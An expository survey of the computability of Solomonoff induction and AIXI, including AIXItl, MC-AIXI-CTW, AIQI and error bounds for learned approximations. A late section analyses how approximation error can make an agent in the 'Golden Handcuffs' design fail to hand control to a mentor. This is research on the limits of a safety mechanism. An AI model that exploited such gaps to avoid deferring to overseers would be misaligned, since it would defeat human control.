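Logicians rank incomputable problems by the searches needed to solve them. One open-ended search, running the program and waiting, is enough to find out whether a program ever halts. Finding out whether a program prints forever would take a separate search for every further symbol, and even a device that answered all halting questions could not solve this problem in general. A program with access to such a device could compute exactly the limit-computable quantities, and each higher level of the ranking requires a stronger device.

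The table combines results from Leike and Hutter's paper and from *On the Computability of AIXI*.

| Quantity | Distance from computable |
|---|---|
| Probability that the universal mixture M gives a string | Lower semicomputable, not computable |
| M's forecast for the next symbol, normalised or not | Limit-computable, but no program can approach it from below or from above in all cases |
| The same forecast without the programs that stop printing | One level above limit-computable on some reference machines |
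| Exact AIXI, original infinite-horizon value | At most two levels above limit-computable, and not limit-computable on some machines |
| Exact AIXI, step-by-step value | At most one level above limit-computable, and not computable on any machine |
| AIXI to within ε of optimal, step-by-step value | Limit-computable, and not computable on some machines |
| Best policy to within ε in a known environment that never ends, with computable discounting | Computable |

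Putnam's construction shows that M is not computable. The proof that M's forecasts are not even lower semicomputable uses the sequences in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it.

Suppose a program could approach all of M's forecasts from below. We could then define a new hypothesis ν that uses M's forecasts for odd-numbered bits and gives probability 1 to a repetition of the previous bit for even-numbered bits. The probability that ν assigns to a string is a product of forecasts, each of which the program can approach from below. This makes ν a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so M dominates it, meaning that M(x) ≥ c · ν(x) for some positive constant c and every string x.

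M(x) is the product of M's forecasts for all the bits of x. When we divide it by ν(x), the forecasts for the odd-numbered bits cancel, which leaves

M(x)/ν(x) = M(x₂ | x₁) · M(x₄ | x₁x₂x₃) · … ≥ c

But Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence of this type on which M's forecast for the repeated bit falls below some fixed number less than 1 infinitely often. If that number is 0.9, a hundred such positions bring the product below 0.00003. Because there are infinitely many such positions, the product tends to zero, which contradicts the inequality. So a program cannot, in general, approximate a forecast with ever better lower bounds that it never has to retract.

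Leike and Hutter show that removing the programs that stop printing, which are responsible for M's missing probability, makes the forecasts harder to compute. Removing a program requires knowing that it will eventually stop printing, and on a suitably built reference machine the resulting forecasts are no longer limit-computable. Levin's decision to keep these programs therefore has a practical benefit, which counts against Sterkenburg's doubts about the enlarged class.

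### Near-optimal AIXI is easier than exact AIXI

*On the Computability of AIXI* also proves that no reference machine makes AIXI computable. If a program could compute AIXI's policy, an environment could run that program. It could give a reward of 0 while the agent follows that policy, and a reward of 1 forever after the first departure. Suppose this environment has a prior weight of 1/1000. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, so the value it expects eventually falls below 1/1000. The environment is deterministic and fits all the evidence, so its weight is still at least 1/1000, and departing is worth at least that much. AIXI would therefore depart, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its policy.

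Ties make it even harder to choose an exactly optimal action. If two actions are both worth exactly 0.6, their estimates may keep overtaking each other, and a program that always picks the action with the higher estimate may switch forever. An agent that accepts a small loss ε can avoid this by keeping its action until another action's estimate is higher by a clear margin, which no longer happens once the estimates have nearly settled.

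The original definition of value, which ignores rewards in histories that later end, raises the difficulty by another level because looking one step further ahead can lower the total if some histories end at that step. Under the step-by-step definition, if rewards are never negative, looking further ahead can only raise the total, and a program can approximate the value. Some policy within ε of optimal is limit-computable, and ε may shrink to zero at any computable rate. The later journal article, *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (2018), also concludes that AIXI is not limit-computable but near-optimal versions are.

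"Near-optimal" here means within ε of the best value after every possible history. This is a much stronger condition than a high Legg-Hutter score, which a finite table of AIXI's first 90 actions can achieve. *On the Computability of AIXI* describes a reference machine on which any policy within 1/9 of optimal would solve the halting problem. This machine puts most of the prior weight on an environment that tests whether the agent can tell if a particular program halts. One action gives reward 1/2 forever. The other gives reward 1 forever if the program halts and ends the environment if it does not. The choices of a near-optimal agent would therefore reveal which programs halt.

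### AIXItl

A limit-computable agent may at any time act on a poor estimate without any sign that it is poor. Hutter's December 2000 report described AIXItl, an agent that relies on proofs instead. It considers only policies that are at most l bits long and compute for at most t steps per round.

Each of these policies is a program that outputs an action together with a rating, a number that claims how much reward the policy can expect. A program could simply claim a high number, so AIXItl proceeds as follows:

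1. Before its first action, it goes through all proofs up to a fixed length in a formal system of logic. It keeps a program only if one of these proofs establishes that, after any history, the program's rating never exceeds its expected reward under the universal mixture.
2. It discards programs longer than l bits and changes the rest so that they stop after t steps in each round. A program that has not finished by then gets a rating of zero.
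3. In each round, it runs all the remaining programs on the history and takes the action of the one with the highest rating.

The leading program can change from round to round, so each program must be able to continue a history that others began.

There are about 2^l programs to run, so each round takes on the order of t · 2^l steps, in addition to the initial proof search. With t = 1,000 and l = 100, which is only enough bits for about twelve letters of text, this is about 10^33 steps. A computer that performs 10^18 steps per second would need 40 million years to choose one action.

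After every history, AIXItl acts on a rating at least as high as that of any program that meets the limits and has a short enough proof about its own expected reward. Only programs with such a proof are compared, so an excellent chess program without one is excluded. AIXItl itself exceeds the time limit, using about 2^l times as much computing time as any program it is compared with. Since the ratings refer to expected reward under the universal mixture, a dogmatic prior would mislead AIXItl as easily as it misleads AIXI.

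### Context trees and sampled futures

Between 2009 and 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues developed MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation that runs on an ordinary computer. It replaces the mixture over programs with context-tree weighting, an earlier method from data compression, and replaces exhaustive planning with random sampling.

A context tree specifies how many of the most recent bits matter for predicting the next one. For each relevant context, the method counts how many times the context has occurred (n) and how many of those times a 1 followed (s). It then predicts a 1 with probability (s + 1/2)/(n + 1), a variant of Laplace's rule.

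Suppose the record is a 1 followed by the eight bits 01010101. A tree that ignores the context sees four zeros and four ones, and gives the eight bits a probability of 0.00107. A tree that looks at the previous bit keeps separate counts for what follows a 0 and what follows a 1. Each count contains four identical bits, with a probability of

1/2 · 3/4 · 5/6 · 7/8 = 0.273

so this tree gives the eight bits a probability of 0.273², or 0.0748. If both trees started with equal weights, the second is now 70 times as probable as the first. The mixture predicts that the alternation will continue with a probability of 0.89.

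With contexts of up to five bits, there are 458,330 trees. The method averages over all of them exactly by mixing, at every branching point, the option of stopping there with that of looking one bit further back. The time per bit grows linearly with the maximum depth. Trees with fewer branches get more weight, so the number of branches takes the place of Kolmogorov complexity. However, the class leaves out any pattern that depends on bits beyond the maximum depth or needs arithmetic, such as a special symbol at every prime-numbered position.

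To plan, the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, simulating complete futures with its model. The search favors actions that did well in earlier simulations but also samples some that it has tried less often. It estimates an action's value by averaging the simulated rewards. A task with four actions and a horizon of 12 steps has about 17 million action sequences, so a few dozen or a few hundred samples cover only a tiny fraction of them.

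The test tasks were small: several mazes and grids, two versions of a puzzle about a tiger behind one of two doors, noughts and crosses, simplified poker, rock-paper-scissors, and a Pac-Man game in which the agent saw only part of the board. According to *A Model-Free Universal AI*, the opponent in rock-paper-scissors played rock again after winning with rock and otherwise played at random.

If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, every action has an expected reward of zero in the current round against random play, so an agent that looks only one round ahead has no reason to prefer any of them. But the opponent's next move is certain after rock beats scissors. The best plan is therefore to play scissors until it loses to rock, and then play paper once. Losing to rock takes three rounds on average, with an expected total reward of zero, and paper then wins 1 in the next round, so the plan earns an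 average of 0.25 per round. To find it, the agent must notice how the opponent's moves depend on the previous round and plan at least two rounds ahead.

### Learning returns instead of planning

Simulating futures before every move takes up most of the computing time. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, February 2026) introduced AIQI, an agent that avoids these simulations by predicting its own return. The return here is the discounted sum of the agent's rewards over the next H steps, rounded down to one of M levels.

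The return of the current step becomes known only H steps later, so AIQI keeps N separate predictors, with N at least H, and each one receives the returns of only every N-th step. Suppose H and N are both 4. At step 21, the relevant predictor receives the history with the returns of steps 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 inserted. These returns are all complete, because the return of step 17 covers the rewards only up to step 20. For each available action, the predictor then assigns a probability to each possible return. AIQI takes the action with the highest expected return, except when it occasionally acts at random.

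Kim and Lee prove that, for any ε > 0, suitable settings keep AIQI's shortfall from eventually exceeding ε, with probability one. For ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, their theorem requires:

- a horizon of 66 steps
- at least 1,000 levels of return
- at least 104 predictors
- random actions no more often than once in a thousand steps

The theorem also requires a grain of truth about AIQI's own returns. A reflective oracle can ensure this, but no ordinary computer has one.

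AIQI is worse than AIXI at learning from someone else's behaviour. Suppose a task has two steps. Pressing button 1 twice gives a reward of 1, pressing it once and then another button gives 0, and starting with any other button gives 0.2. If a demonstrator who starts with button 1 presses it again only one time in ten, the average return from starting with button 1 is 0.1 in the demonstrator's record. AIQI would therefore start with another button, while AIXI would work out the rules from the same record and press button 1 twice. AIQI can correct this mistake only by acting for itself, because its own second press will then improve.

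For the experiments in their appendix, Kim and Lee used context-tree weighting for the return predictors and compared the result with MC-AIXI-CTW on three tasks, with eight runs each. The settings were:

| Task | Horizon | Levels of return (AIQI) | Context depth in bits | Simulations per move (MC-AIXI-CTW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 4 | 9 | 32 | 200 |
| Simplified poker | 2 | 9 | 42 | 200 |
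| 4 × 4 grid | 12 | 13 | 96 | 40 |

For the same computing time, AIQI earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW on all three tasks. AIQI ran for 100,000 steps and MC-AIXI-CTW for 10,000, and Kim and Lee cut the number of simulations on the grid to keep the running time manageable. They note that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. The experiments show that AIQI needs less computation per step, but they don't show that it learns from less data.

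They also have little to do with the theorem. With only nine levels of return, the theorem's conditions rule out any tolerance below 1, and every policy achieves a tolerance of 1. Context trees also don't guarantee a grain of truth.

### Networks trained on random programs

In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya, Hutter and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the universal mixture. They ran random programs, limited in length and running time, on a universal machine and trained the networks to predict the output. Larger networks generally did better, and training on this data also improved their predictions of other kinds of sequences, such as those from context trees. Grau-Moya and colleagues concluded that the output of random programs is useful training data for general predictors.

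This works because, when each training sequence comes from a program drawn at random, the weighted mixture over those programs has the lowest average log loss of any predictor. Any other predictor's average loss is higher by η, the relative entropy between the mixture and that predictor. The network's parameters stay fixed after training, so it adapts to a new sequence only through the part it has already read, much as the mixture shifts its weights.

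Later work has developed the idea. Peter Bloem studied pre-training on the output of random computations in 2025, and Tim Genewein and colleagues reviewed the idea in 2026 as a form of learned data compression. Suwandi points out in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) that none of this work certifies how small η is for any network in use.

### A small average gap and one large failure

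Li and Teng asked in October 2026 how much of Solomonoff's guarantee still holds when η is small but not zero. The approximation adds at most 0.69 · η to the total squared error on average over all environments, weighted by their priors. In a single environment of complexity K, however, the added error can reach the order of η · 2^K.

If η = 0.001 bits and K = 20, the average excess is at most 0.0007, but the excess in a single environment can be on the order of 0.001 · 2^20, or about 1,000. The exact mixture has a total error of at most 13.9 in that environment.

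To see how both can be true, suppose the environment prints a certain string and then zeros forever, and the mixture gives that string a probability of 2^(−20). The approximate predictor copies the mixture everywhere except after this string, where it treats the next 1,048 bits as coin flips. Each altered forecast adds at most one bit of log loss, but the mixture gives the string less than a one in a million chance of occurring. The average gap is therefore at most

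1,048 · 2^(−20) < 0.001

In the rare environment, the string always occurs. Each of the 1,048 forecasts then assigns probability 1/2 to a zero that is certain to occur, which adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of 524. Weighted by 2^(−20), this total adds only 0.0005 to the average over all environments.

Li and Teng prove that such failures are possible in infinitely many computable environments, even if the average gap is tiny. They suggest that this helps explain why language models can score well on benchmarks and still fail on rare tasks. However, the theorem shows only that such a predictor exists, not that training would produce one.

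The remedy they analyse is to deliberately include rare tasks in the training data. If one percent of the training sequences come from the rare environment, and the gap on the new data is again 0.001, the total error there is at most 5.8. This requires knowing in advance which rare environments matter. Another option is to train on the square of the log loss, which penalises large failures more heavily. The worst-case term then grows only with the square root of 2^K, but the bound also gains a term that grows slowly with sequence length.

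Approximation also makes the choice of reference machine more important. With the exact mixture, switching machines adds at most about c bits to the total log loss, where c is the length in bits of a translator between them. But when an approximation is trained on one machine and judged by the prior of another, Li and Teng's bound contains η multiplied by 4^c. With a translator of only ten bits, 4^c is about a million, so a gap of η = 0.001 could again grow to an error of around 1,000, even on average.

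### When the approximation also has to act

An agent that plans with a learned model also decides which situations the model has to predict, and it tends to choose those where the model is too optimistic. Suwandi gives an example with a sequence of binary actions and one reward at the end. Every sequence has a 1/2 chance of a reward of 1, except the all-zero sequence, which has a 1/4 chance. The model puts this last chance at 3/4 and is right about everything else. If there are 20 actions and the training data come from random play, the all-zero sequence appears about once in a million attempts, so the model's average gap is less than a millionth of a bit. Yet a planner that uses the model will choose this sequence, which lowers its expected reward from 1/2 to 1/4.

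Suwandi measures the problem with a coverage ratio κ, which compares how likely the agent is to reach a situation with how often the training data contain it. If the agent always takes an action that appears one time in a hundred in the training data, κ is 100. The excess prediction error in one environment can then reach the order of κ · η · 2^K, or 100,000 in the example with K = 20. The full factor 2^K applies only if the agent's history has already revealed which environment it is in, and it disappears if nothing distinguishes the environments before the forecasts.

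The bound on lost reward is more encouraging. If κ has the same upper limit for the best policy and the chosen one, and the agent plans perfectly in its model, it loses at most √(1.39 · κ · η) in value, with κ set to that limit. For η = 0.001, this is 0.04 when κ is 1 and 0.37 when κ is 100. But the bound applies to the average loss under the mixture, and the loss in the true environment can be much larger. For example, if two environments are equally likely and the better of two actions in one is the worse in the other, a tiny error in the model can decide which action the agent takes. The agent may then lose everything in the environment it actually faces, even though its average loss over the two is zero.

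Approximation also weakens safety mechanisms that rely on the agent's value estimates. In a 2026 design called Golden Handcuffs, the agent hands control to a mentor when the best value it can expect falls below a threshold. The agent considers rewards as low as −L possible. Suwandi shows that an error of b in the probabilities of whole histories can shift the expected value by (L + 1) · b. With L = 10 and b = 0.04, the shift is 0.44, and the approximate agent may fail to call the mentor whenever the ideal value is within 0.44 of the threshold. Raising the threshold by 0.44 prevents such failures but makes the agent call the mentor more often. Unusual situations need an even larger margin. After a history that occurs once in a thousand training runs, the gap can be a whole bit even if the average gap is only 0.001 bits.

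### Is the ideal a standard to approximate?

Rathmanner and Hutter describe Solomonoff's mixture as a gold standard for practical methods. Sven Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* questions whether it can play this role. Defenders answer the objection about the choice of reference machine by noting that all universal mixtures converge as data accumulate, and the objection about computability by pointing to computable approximations. Neth argues that these answers conflict, because computable approximations need not converge to each other.

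Suppose A is a computable approximation on one machine, and z is the sequence that Putnam's construction builds against A. An approximation B on another machine may include the program for z among its hypotheses, in which case B's forecasts on z approach certainty. A never gives the next bit of z a probability above one half, so the two disagree forever. Letting A compute for longer at each step doesn't help, because as long as a program sets the schedule, the whole procedure is still a computable predictor and Putnam's construction still applies.

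A defender can reply that such failures are extremely improbable according to the mixture itself. Suwandi proves that no computable predictor's gap to the mixture stays bounded as sequences get longer. The failure on z alone forces a gap of at least w · n − 1 bits after n symbols, where w is the weight of z. But if the program for A takes 1,000 bits, w may be around 2^(−1000), and the failure would have no noticeable effect on any sequence short enough to occur in practice. So Neth's argument does not show that approximations do badly on average. However, the average uses the weights of one reference machine, and by Li and Teng's bound, switching to another machine can multiply the gap a millionfold even when the translator between them is short. Neth's dilemma therefore remains even if we ask only for good average performance.

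Sterkenburg objects that the standard excludes no computable method of prediction, because one can always choose a universal machine and finite limits on computation that make the method count as an approximation of the mixture. One could therefore describe machine learning as approaching the ideal no matter what state the field was in. He calls the advice to approximate the mixture "exceedingly weak" because it does not specify which of the infinitely many mixtures to approximate or which approximations are better in the short term.

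*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) defends the ideal with a new theorem about a version of Solomonoff induction that has access to an oracle. Another predictor can beat this version only to the extent that it already contains information about the data. This is a good reason to regard the mixture as the limit of learning without prior knowledge. But it does not answer Sterkenburg, because practical methods have no oracle and benefit from prior knowledge.

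The work on trained networks partly answers Sterkenburg's question about which approximations are better. For a fixed reference machine and time limit, the gap η ranks all predictors. One can compare two predictors without computing the ideal by running random programs, measuring each predictor's average log loss on the output, and preferring the one with the lower loss. This works because the difference between their losses equals the difference between their gaps. The choice of machine and time limit is still open.

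Even under this ranking, a better-ranked model can lead an agent to choose worse actions. In Suwandi's example with 20 actions, the model is within a millionth of a bit of the truth. A much cruder model that gives every action sequence the same chance of reward, say 0.4, has a larger gap, but a planner using it does not favor the one bad sequence. If that planner breaks ties at random, it will almost always earn more reward than a planner using the more accurate model.
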